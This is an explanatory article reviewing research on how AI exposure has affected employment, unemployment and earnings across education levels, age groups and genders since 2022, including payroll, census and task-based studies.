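Robots also can't do most nursing work yet, according to Anthropic. They can't safely handle a frail patient's body, and the patient may not want them to. Regulation could keep people in these jobs even after the technology improves.

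Robots can't yet do about a quarter of physical work. Each year, they have become able to do about 2 percent of the work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, it would take about 34 years to halve what remains. Better AI could speed this up, especially for tasks where robots are limited by their judgment rather than their hands.

If robots became cheap while these limits remained, the least exposed work would no longer have a typical level of schooling. It would include general maintenance by workers with a high school diploma and the hands-on part of nursing, which usually requires a bachelor's degree.

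## What has happened to workers at each education level since 2022?

Employment in the United States has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and experienced workers in exposed jobs have done about as well as other workers their age. The clearest losses are among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations and among new graduates with exposed majors. Among workers with a high school diploma or less, outcomes in the more exposed jobs have improved for men and worsened for women.

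These studies compare workers who are more and less exposed to AI, so anything else that affected exposed jobs in the same years, such as higher interest rates or a slump in tech hiring, can look like an effect of AI.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

From 2022 to the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose fastest in the occupations least exposed to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy research organization in Washington, sorted occupations into five equal groups by AIOE score. The unemployment rate rose by 0.94 percentage points in the least exposed group, where workers have less schooling and 70 percent are men, and by 0.30 points in the most exposed group. If AI were putting large numbers of educated people out of work, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed group.

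They also checked whether people were leaving exposed jobs without becoming unemployed. The most exposed group had the lowest share of workers who left the labor force within a year, and that share had been roughly flat since 2022. Workers in that group were also less likely than in 2018 to move to a less exposed occupation.

The unemployment result depends somewhat on the exposure measure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared the most exposed workers with everyone else using five measures. On two, including the beta score with GPT-4's ratings, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers between 2022–23 and 2024–25.

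AI may still have had an effect, even though unemployment rose more among the least exposed workers. Workers with little schooling often lose their jobs first when the economy slows, so unemployment in exposed jobs might have risen by less than 0.30 points without AI. The data also end in early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory used observed exposure instead. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent with no observed exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is normally about 3 percent, so they would notice if it doubled, as the national rate did in the 2007–2009 recession, but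 could miss an increase to 3.5 percent.

Unemployment rates are also a poor way to detect a slowdown in hiring. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a new graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation's rate. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. In occupations with no observed exposure, about 2 percent of young people started a job each month, with little change over time. In the most exposed occupations, the rate after ChatGPT's release was on average 14 percent lower than in 2022.

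That drop is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 had no similar drop. The young people who didn't get these jobs may have stayed where they were, found other work or gone back to school. However, a much larger set of records also shows weaker hiring of young people.

### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by beta score.

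Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, employment rose by about 10 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been about 110, which is why the paper describes young workers' employment in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would otherwise be.

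Almost half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs that exposed jobs didn't match, so the figure is not a count of lost jobs. The gap would widen if warehouses or hospitals hired more young people for reasons unrelated to AI, even if no office cut a job. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent.

The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. It comes from weaker hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. But Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite California research that found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers, so weaker hiring may not be the only cause everywhere.

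Weak hiring of young people is compatible with stable unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. If the same is true of exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall in young workers amounts to less than 2 percent of all exposed workers. Many of the people who weren't hired will have found other work. Massenkoff and McCrory could also detect only differences of about one percentage point or more.

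The best evidence in the payroll data that AI plays a part comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Researchers used Claude records to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. Where use of AI to automate tasks is one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers is about 10 percentage points lower. Use of AI to help workers has no clear link with young people's employment. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce this difference. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes the results very little.

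The 19 percent figure probably overstates the national gap, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The authors compared their data with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

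The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Their results conflict for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell 7.4 points behind in the payroll data but moved 24.5 points ahead in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which may explain part of the difference. The finding is therefore most reliable for white-collar industries, where many jobs require a degree.

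### Is the cause AI exposure or education?

Exposed occupations employ many more graduates than unexposed ones, so the payroll gap could reflect a bad job market for graduates in general. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in 2017. In effect, they compared exposed and unexposed occupations with similar shares of graduates.

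The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The first row covers firms with continuous records since 2018, and the second covers firms with records since 2021. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Firms with records since | Without education control | With education control |
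|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −17.9 (−25.0 to −10.8) | −9.1 (−19.5 to +1.3) |
| 2021 | −19.3 (−25.8 to −12.8) | −5.9 (−20.6 to +8.8) |

The control removes about half of the gap in the first sample and more than two-thirds in the second. No other control has nearly as large an effect. Controls for interest rates and two measures of remote work left the gap in the first sample between 15 and 18 points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose young people's employment changed as follows:

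| Type of occupation | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly graduates | −14% | −5% |
| Few graduates | −4% | +5% |

If 90 percent of young workers in exposed jobs are in the first row, and 90 percent of those in unexposed jobs are in the second, employment falls by 13 percent in exposed jobs and rises by 4 percent in unexposed ones, a gap of 17 points. Within each row, the gap is only 9 points. The other 8 points arise because graduate occupations did worse at both levels of exposure, and most exposed workers are in them.

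The meaning of those 8 points depends on why graduate occupations did worse. The cause may have had nothing to do with AI. For example, the pandemic disrupted schools and colleges, so employers may have hired fewer recent graduates because they were less well prepared than earlier ones. Education would then be a rival explanation, and the smaller estimate would be closer to AI's effect.

Alternatively, AI itself may have hurt graduate occupations. LLMs are best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, and occupations employ many graduates because their tasks require that knowledge. An occupation's share of graduates would then partly measure how much of its work AI can do, perhaps better than the beta score does. Controlling for that share would remove some of AI's effect, so the larger estimate would be closer to the truth. The authors therefore treat the two estimates as the ends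 of a range.

We can't tell from the regression which is right, because few occupations have many graduates and low exposure, or few graduates and high exposure. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation. The confidence intervals widen so much because the comparison depends on a few unusual occupations. With the control, both intervals include zero, but they also include a gap of 18 points.

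In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. The difference is visible up to age 30. Poor preparation among graduates can't easily explain this, because most workers in these occupations never finished college. However, many exposed jobs that need no degree are clerical, and older software was already reducing demand for clerks.

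In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made less difference. This fits a general slump in graduate hiring. It could also mean that AI affects nearly all of these occupations, so differences in their exposure scores matter less.

### New graduates with exposed majors

Comparing graduates only with other graduates avoids part of this problem, because they all have the same level of schooling. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) compared graduates by the AI exposure of their college majors. They scored each major by averaging the exposure of the tasks in the occupations its graduates entered soon after college. They used data from before LLMs spread, so later changes in graduates' occupations couldn't affect the scores.

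The authors sorted majors into ten groups by AI exposure and linked graduation records to employment and earnings. This method covers graduates wherever they work, as *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill 2026) points out. A study of occupations would count a computer science graduate who serves coffee as a worker in a low-exposure job and miss that AI may have affected their career.

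Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the majors most exposed to AI, and nursing and education are among the least, according to Palmer (2026) in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*. The September version of the paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates in the most exposed group became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. The paper compares this loss of earnings to the effect of graduating into a large recession.

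About half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that hire these graduates, and the other half came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The employment measure counts anyone who worked at all in the quarter after graduation, even for a few weeks at a shop. This is one reason the earnings loss is a better measure of how graduates were doing than the 5-point drop in employment.

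The losses shrink in the years after graduation, and graduates who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release switch jobs more often. Many of them probably took a poor first job and then found a better one. Graduates with the most exposed majors hadn't fully recovered by the time the data ended.

A shock that hit all graduates equally can't explain these results, because it would also have hurt nurses and teachers. But the study can't separate the effects of AI from those of a shock to particular majors. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hurt computer science graduates even without AI. Hill notes that the most exposed group's earnings had weakened before ChatGPT's release, although they fell substantially further afterward.

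Research on industries has found a similar pattern. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) describes an April 2026 Census paper in which Tucker used records that link workers to their employers. Employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. These government records make it less likely that ADP's choice of clients produced the payroll result. But the most exposed industries are mostly in software and information technology, so the slump in tech hiring may also affect this comparison.

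An EIG study gives some reason to doubt how far graduates have moved away from their fields. The researchers identified the three most common occupations for each degree and checked what share of later graduates entered them. That share has changed little, both for computer science and for all the most exposed degrees. Some of the disagreement with the Census results may come from timing, because those results are strongest right after graduation and many people later move to better jobs.

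### Graduates and young workers without degrees

The majors study covers only graduates, so it can't show whether they have done worse than people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, made this comparison using Current Population Survey data from June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because new graduates look for work then. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

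Fairlie and Wu looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Compared with the previous four summers, these graduates' unemployment rate didn't rise significantly more than that of older graduates or of young workers without a college degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but again there was no significant increase in 2026.

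This result conflicts less with the Census study than it seems to. If each group of majors had a tenth of all graduates, a 5-point drop in employment in the most exposed group alone would lower the average for all graduates by only half a point. A survey with relatively few recent graduates could easily miss that. Graduates who take restaurant jobs also don't count as unemployed. And if AI had already hurt graduates from 2023 to 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would show only further harm.

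Young graduates have lost some of their usual advantage. Unemployment among men aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree has risen since the pandemic and is approaching the rate for men of the same age without one, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM). Gioino reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, above the national rate. Another 42 percent were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

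Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, according to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market, because young workers without degrees are much less exposed to it. This is a good argument against AI as the only cause, but weaker evidence that AI has no effect on graduates, since a general slowdown could raise unemployment in both groups while AI raises it further among graduates. Graduates who take restaurant and retail jobs may also leave fewer openings for people without degrees.

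Despite the losses, about 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, according to the EPI analysis.

### Men and women without a bachelor's degree

Averages for people without degrees combine very different results for men and women. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years in between. It uses O\*NET data to score 480 occupations for AI exposure and the Current Population Survey to count their workers.

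The table shows the results by education level reported in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026). Each figure is the difference in employment change associated with one more point of exposure.

| Worker's education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

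These numbers compare occupations with different exposure scores. If two occupations are one point apart, the number of men with a diploma or less changed by 8.8 percent more in the more exposed one, and the number of women at that education level changed by 9.5 percent less. The numbers don't mean that men's employment grew by 8.8 percent, or that it grew because jobs became more exposed over time.

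Pew's chart runs from 0 to 3.5, so one point is more than a quarter of the scale. For men of all education levels, the estimated change in employment rises from −4.9 percent at a score of 0 to +17.8 percent at 3.5, which is about 6.3 percent per point, compounded. In an occupation with a score of 1, men's employment therefore grew by only about 1 percent. For women of all education levels, the estimates are close to zero across the scale.

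Men and women tend to hold different jobs, which probably explains much of the difference. Relatively few men without a bachelor's degree work in exposed jobs, so their gains there involve few people. Women with similar schooling hold many of the clerical jobs that BLS expects to shrink, partly because of older software.

Rising education levels may explain another part of the women's decline. If a secretary with only a high school diploma retires and a college graduate replaces her, the number of women with only a diploma in that exposed occupation falls even though the job still exists. Pew's figures fit this explanation. Women's total employment shows almost no link with exposure, but the link is clearly negative in both groups without a bachelor's degree. An increase in the number of women with degrees, who tend to work in exposed occupations, could explain the difference.

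Pew's analysis can't show that AI caused any of these changes, and Pew doesn't claim it can. It measures change from 2017–19, so the results include changes during the pandemic and any trends already under way. Without separate figures for 2019 to 2022, there is no way to tell how much of the change came after ChatGPT's release.

The payroll data are another reason for caution about attributing the difference between men and women to AI. According to Fortune (2026), employment has grown more slowly for women than for men aged 22 to 25 at every level of exposure, and the gap is almost as large in low-exposure jobs as in high-exposure ones. Most of the overall difference is because women more often work in exposed occupations. These data cover only young workers and don't separate them by education, so they don't contradict Pew's finding for women with a diploma or less. But they show that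 employment can grow more slowly for young women than for young men for reasons that exposure scores don't measure.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Jobs exposed to AI started to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues reported this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming unemployment benefits.

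The probability of claiming benefits is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, then narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. But in the most exposed groups, the probability rose mainly before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. If ChatGPT had caused the increase, we would expect it to have come mainly after the release.

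Frank and his coauthors think interest rates are a likely cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and the gap narrowed as rates rose. Their model showed a large effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release, but when they added interest rates, exposure after the release explained almost nothing more. Researchers who only compare the years before and after November 2022 could therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI.

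Unemployment claims miss most new graduates, who often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so the researchers also looked at about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same point after graduation, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They also got a smaller share of high-paying jobs, which suggests the graduate job market was weak in general.

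The researchers also used 3 million course syllabi to measure how closely each graduate's coursework matched tasks that LLMs can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more exposed coursework found jobs slightly sooner than similar graduates. This result and the Census result can both be true, because the Census study compares majors such as computer science and nursing, while the syllabus analysis compares graduates within the same broad field. A computer science graduate could do worse than a nursing graduate, even if graduates of more exposed computing programs do slightly better than those from less exposed ones. The effects are small. The syllabi end in 2017, so they are weak evidence of what colleges teach now.

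Frank and colleagues argue that controlling for education should shrink the payroll study's gap in this way if the cause is a weak market for all new graduates rather than LLMs replacing workers in particular occupations. This is the first of the two accounts above, in which education is an alternative explanation to AI, and the LinkedIn results give it some support.

The decline began before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused the first part of it, but AI could still have added to it later. In the longer payroll series, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed from 2018–19 to mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to about its 2018–19 level, and by June 2026 it had fallen roughly another 17 points. The end of the pandemic hiring boom can explain the first fall, but it is a poor explanation for a further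 decline that lasted more than three years.

Interest rates also explain the later years less well, because they stabilized and then fell while the payroll gap kept widening. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies.

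Slower changes, such as remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, and the pandemic's effects on education, remain possible explanations. To separate these from AI, researchers would need records that link individual workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Frank and his coauthors describe research that comes close. It found that employment of junior workers declined from 2023 at firms that advertised jobs specifically in generative AI, compared with firms that did not. But it also found that junior employment overall had stopped keeping up with senior employment by mid-2022. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire.

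## Does a degree help a worker whose job is exposed?

A degree seems to help experienced professionals in exposed jobs more than it helps new graduates. It could protect workers because jobs that require one may combine well with AI, graduates may recover more easily from losing a job, and AI may take over only part of their work. But much of the evidence is about occupations, savings or experience rather than the degree itself. And if AI can do the hardest part of a job, the years of training for that part may lose much of their value.

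### Jobs that AI may complement

AI complements workers when it makes their remaining work more valuable. The AIOE doesn't distinguish this from replacing them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, therefore adjusted it for how likely people are to stay in charge of work that AI could do. Their complementarity measure, θ, is the average of six O\*NET-based scores:

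- **Communication:** talking face to face and speaking in public.
- **Responsibility:** answering for results and for other people's health.
- **Physical conditions:** working outdoors or close to others.
- **Criticality:** how serious errors are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions.
- **Routine:** how unstructured the work is and how little of it machines already do.
- **Skills:** the occupation's job zone, which combines education, experience and training.

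The authors divide the average by 100 and use it to reduce the exposure score:

Adjusted exposure = AIOE × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ of any occupation, at 0.31, and oral surgeons have the highest, at 0.78. Suppose two jobs both have an exposure of 0.90, but one has a θ of 0.45 and the other 0.70. Their adjusted scores would be 0.77 and 0.55. Among real jobs, telemarketers and lawyers have similar exposure, but lawyers have much higher complementarity, partly because they have to persuade judges and juries in person.

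Adjusting for complementarity lowers the exposure scores of managers and professionals and leaves clerical workers with the highest scores. But graduates are more likely than other workers to have highly exposed jobs, whether complementarity is high or low. In Britain, 36 percent of graduates work in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, compared with 26 percent of people who left school earliest. For jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, the shares are over 50 percent and 17 percent. Among people in highly exposed jobs, therefore, about 40 percent of graduates and 60 percent of those who left school earliest are in the riskier, low-complementarity jobs.

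This comparison is partly circular, because the skills score already includes education. Moving from job zone 2 to job zone 4 adds 40 points to one of the six scores, which raises θ by about 0.07, or a seventh of its full range. According to IMF slides (2024), no single component drives the differences among occupations, but skills clearly matter for managers, professionals and technicians. The circularity therefore exaggerates the advantage of graduate jobs but does not account for all of it.

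A more serious problem is that θ depends on the researchers' judgment about which work people will want to keep in human hands. They chose 11 of O\*NET's 57 descriptions of working conditions for this purpose, and they acknowledge that the measure could become less relevant as AI gets more accurate and people trust it more.

In *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) looked instead at how difficult the exposed work is. For each job, it averaged O\*NET's ratings of how complex the work is in the 16 activities that Pew's analysts had rated as highly exposed. Payroll clerks and engineers both process information, for example, but engineers usually have to do it at a higher level. CEA assumed that difficult work is costly to automate fully, and that employers will therefore use AI to help the people who do it.

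About 20 percent of American workers are in jobs that CEA classifies as highly exposed to AI, and roughly half of those are in jobs that also have low performance requirements. These workers are disproportionately likely to have only a high school diploma or some college. Among architects and engineers, 90 percent are in highly exposed jobs, but only 4 percent are in highly exposed jobs with low performance requirements.

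Employment in the low-requirement jobs has grown more slowly than in other exposed jobs for nearly two decades. The Upjohn Institute's comparison of job projections, described earlier, shows a similar split by education. However, the slower growth began too long ago to be mainly due to LLMs. CEA's measure of difficulty also correlates at 0.61 with an older measure of abstract work, which computers complemented. It may therefore identify people who benefited from computers, and they won't necessarily benefit from AI.

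### Recovering from job loss

Graduates might also cope better if they do lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated the adaptive capacity of workers in 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. Their index has four components:

- **Savings:** the median worker's liquid wealth after subtracting unsecured debt. It leaves out homes, vehicles and businesses.
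- **Transferable skills:** how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Location:** how densely employment is concentrated in the places where the workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The paper puts the four measures on a common scale, averages them with equal weights and converts the result to a percentile. A score of 75 means that an occupation's average worker is better placed than 75 percent of American workers.

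Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, work in occupations in the lowest quarter of adaptive capacity, mostly clerical and administrative jobs.

| Occupation | Exposure (beta score) | Adaptive capacity percentile | Workers |
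|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |

Financial analysts and office clerks have the same exposure, but their adaptive capacity is at nearly opposite ends of the scale. Interpreters and translators are an exception to the education pattern because they usually need a bachelor's degree but have very high exposure and low adaptive capacity.

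Education isn't one of the index's four components, so the result doesn't show that a degree helps people recover. Savings have the strongest correlation with exposure of the four (0.59), while transferable skills have a much weaker one (0.23). Workers in exposed jobs therefore look resilient largely because they have more money. Savings let people search longer and keep paying their bills, but the research Manning and Aguirre review offers little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without noticeably raising later wages.

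Findings conflict on whether education reduces the wages workers lose when they are displaced. Manning and Aguirre cite work by Braga in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost about 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who hadn't finished high school. Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among more educated workers in Sweden. Even a graduate who loses a larger share of pay can still earn more than a less educated worker. For example, a 20 percent cut from $80,000 leaves $64,000, while a 3 percent cut from $35,000 leaves about $34,000.

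Most of this research also concerns job losses that left the rest of the labor market fairly healthy. Financial analysts whose company closes can apply for similar work elsewhere, but if AI reduces demand for analysts everywhere, it will probably also reduce demand in occupations that use similar skills. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their index could fail if AI made whole sets of skills redundant. In that case, savings would still help workers, but skills that transfer only to other exposed jobs would not.

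### When AI does only part of a job

In the historical patent study, occupations fared better when their exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, which left workers other tasks to switch to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found a similar effect of AI inside companies from 2010 to 2023. They identified what each company used AI for from the résumés of employees who built AI applications, then matched these uses to the tasks of its other workers.

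When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks was one standard deviation higher, its share of employment at the company was about 14.5 percent lower after five years. When exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share was about 7.5 percent higher. The share of an occupation one standard deviation above average on both would therefore be roughly 7 percent lower.

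Companies with better prospects may adopt more AI, which could distort the results. To reduce this problem, the study used the universities where each company had traditionally recruited to predict its AI use. Companies that happened to recruit from universities whose graduates later moved into AI could adopt it more easily.

Companies that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people overall. Well-paid jobs were the most exposed on average, but they benefited the most from having that exposure concentrated in a few tasks, and they were more common at the growing companies. On balance, their share of employment rose slightly compared with low-paid, less exposed jobs. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation jobs also lost employment share, even though AI could do little of the work, because their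 employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

The study sorts jobs by pay rather than education, but many of the well-paid jobs require a degree. Its main limitation is that most of its data predate generative AI, which can help with far more of an office job than earlier AI could.

If AI can fully do a share *p* of a job's tasks and can't do the rest at all, the job's average exposure is *p*. The concentration of that exposure, measured by its variance across tasks as in the historical patent study, is *p* × (1 − *p*).

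| Tasks AI can do | Average exposure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

As the share of a job's tasks exposed to AI rises to half, average exposure and the concentration of exposure both rise, so concentration offsets some of the harm. Beyond half, average exposure keeps rising but concentration falls, because the worker has fewer tasks to switch to. This protection is therefore least reliable in the most exposed office jobs, including those that require a degree.

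### Reasons to doubt the protection

Doing difficult analytical work does not seem to protect people from AI. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) compared Current Population Survey data from the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. They found that rising AI exposure was associated with larger declines in employment and full-time work in occupations that rely heavily on complex reasoning. Jobs made up of manual tasks were less affected, and some gained workers.

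In the study, college-educated workers had smaller declines in employment but larger changes in their hours and working arrangements. A degree may have helped them keep a job without protecting their hours. Higher interest rates and the slump in tech hiring also affected analytical jobs in these years, so the study is only weak evidence that AI caused the changes.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a degree helps these workers. LLMs cheaply supply much of the codified knowledge that degrees certify, such as accounting rules. An employer that once paid for someone who knew the rules may now pay mostly for someone who can tell when the AI has applied them wrongly. College teaches some of that judgment, but people also learn much of it through practice.

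Researchers have tested whether AI reduces the advantage of more skilled workers. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most, which narrowed the gap between them and the stronger ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond later found a similar pattern in a workplace, among customer support agents. Novices became much more productive with an AI assistant, while the most experienced agents gained little.

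Some later work shows a different pattern. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, businesses that had been doing well improved, and those that had been doing badly got worse. One possible reason is that business advice is open-ended, so the owner has to judge which suggestions to follow. A support agent, by contrast, can often use a suggested reply as it is.

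These experiments are about skill rather than schooling. They suggest that AI can shrink a good worker's advantage on tasks where its answers need little checking. They don't show that someone without a degree could use AI to do a graduate's job, because everyone in the writing experiment had been to college and customer support usually requires only a high school diploma. Dominski and Lee caution that trials of this kind measure isolated tasks and may not predict effects on the wider economy.

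Experience may matter more than a degree. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed, only young workers in exposed jobs fell behind. Many of them had the same degrees as their older coworkers, so the degree alone can't explain why the older workers did better.

One explanation is that experienced workers have tacit knowledge that AI lacks. Another is that companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss employees. If so, experienced workers are protected mainly by already having a job, and that protection could disappear if they lost it. The payroll gap comes mostly from weaker hiring, which fits both explanations.

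### Easy tasks and hard tasks

These arguments conflict less if we consider which of a job's tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) observe in *Expertise* that most jobs combine tasks almost anyone could do with tasks that take training. In their model, workers must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the job.

In an invented example, a loan office job has four tasks: filing forms (difficulty 1), answering routine questions (3), checking accounts (5) and judging unusual applications (7). Of every 100 job seekers, 50 can check accounts, and 20 of those can also judge unusual applications.

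| AI takes over | Average difficulty of remaining tasks | Hardest remaining task | Job seekers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Filing forms | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Judging unusual applications | 3 | 5 | 50 |

If AI files the forms, loan officers spend more of their time on work that few people can do, so their pay tends to rise. The average skill required also rises, and a trainee who could mainly file forms is no longer worth hiring. If AI judges the unusual applications instead, 30 more people qualify for the job, and the added competition pushes pay down. AI removes one of the four tasks in both cases, so an exposure score that weights the tasks equally would be the same.

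Two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018 show both outcomes. In bookkeeping, computers took over many of the simpler tasks, so the remaining work involved more problem-solving. In stock and inventory work, they took over relatively skilled tasks, such as checking records and computing prices, and left people to count and shelve goods. The pay figures below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

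| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Stock clerks' pay fell by 13 percent, but the number of jobs nearly tripled. A worker who cares about pay and one who is looking for a first job could therefore disagree about which kind of automation is better.

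A wider test of the model compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. The expertise a task requires was estimated from its vocabulary, with words that are rare in everyday English and specific to one field treated as a sign of expertise. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18 percent higher pay. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade.

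The pay result is easier to interpret than the employment result. Bookkeeping jobs may have disappeared because fewer people qualified, as in the model, or, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge, because faster bookkeepers could do all the work companies wanted. They also can't fully separate how much of the higher pay went to the same workers and how much came from a change in who does the job.

Expertise isn't the same as schooling. In 1980, workers with graduate degrees were in occupations averaging only half a standard deviation more expertise than those of workers who hadn't finished high school. The occupations of construction workers and mechanics scored 0.69 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.09 for those of professionals. The vocabulary method probably exaggerates expertise in the trades, because they have many specialized words for tools and materials, but a roofer or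 an electrician can still have scarce expertise without a degree.

### A new graduate, a professional and a clerk

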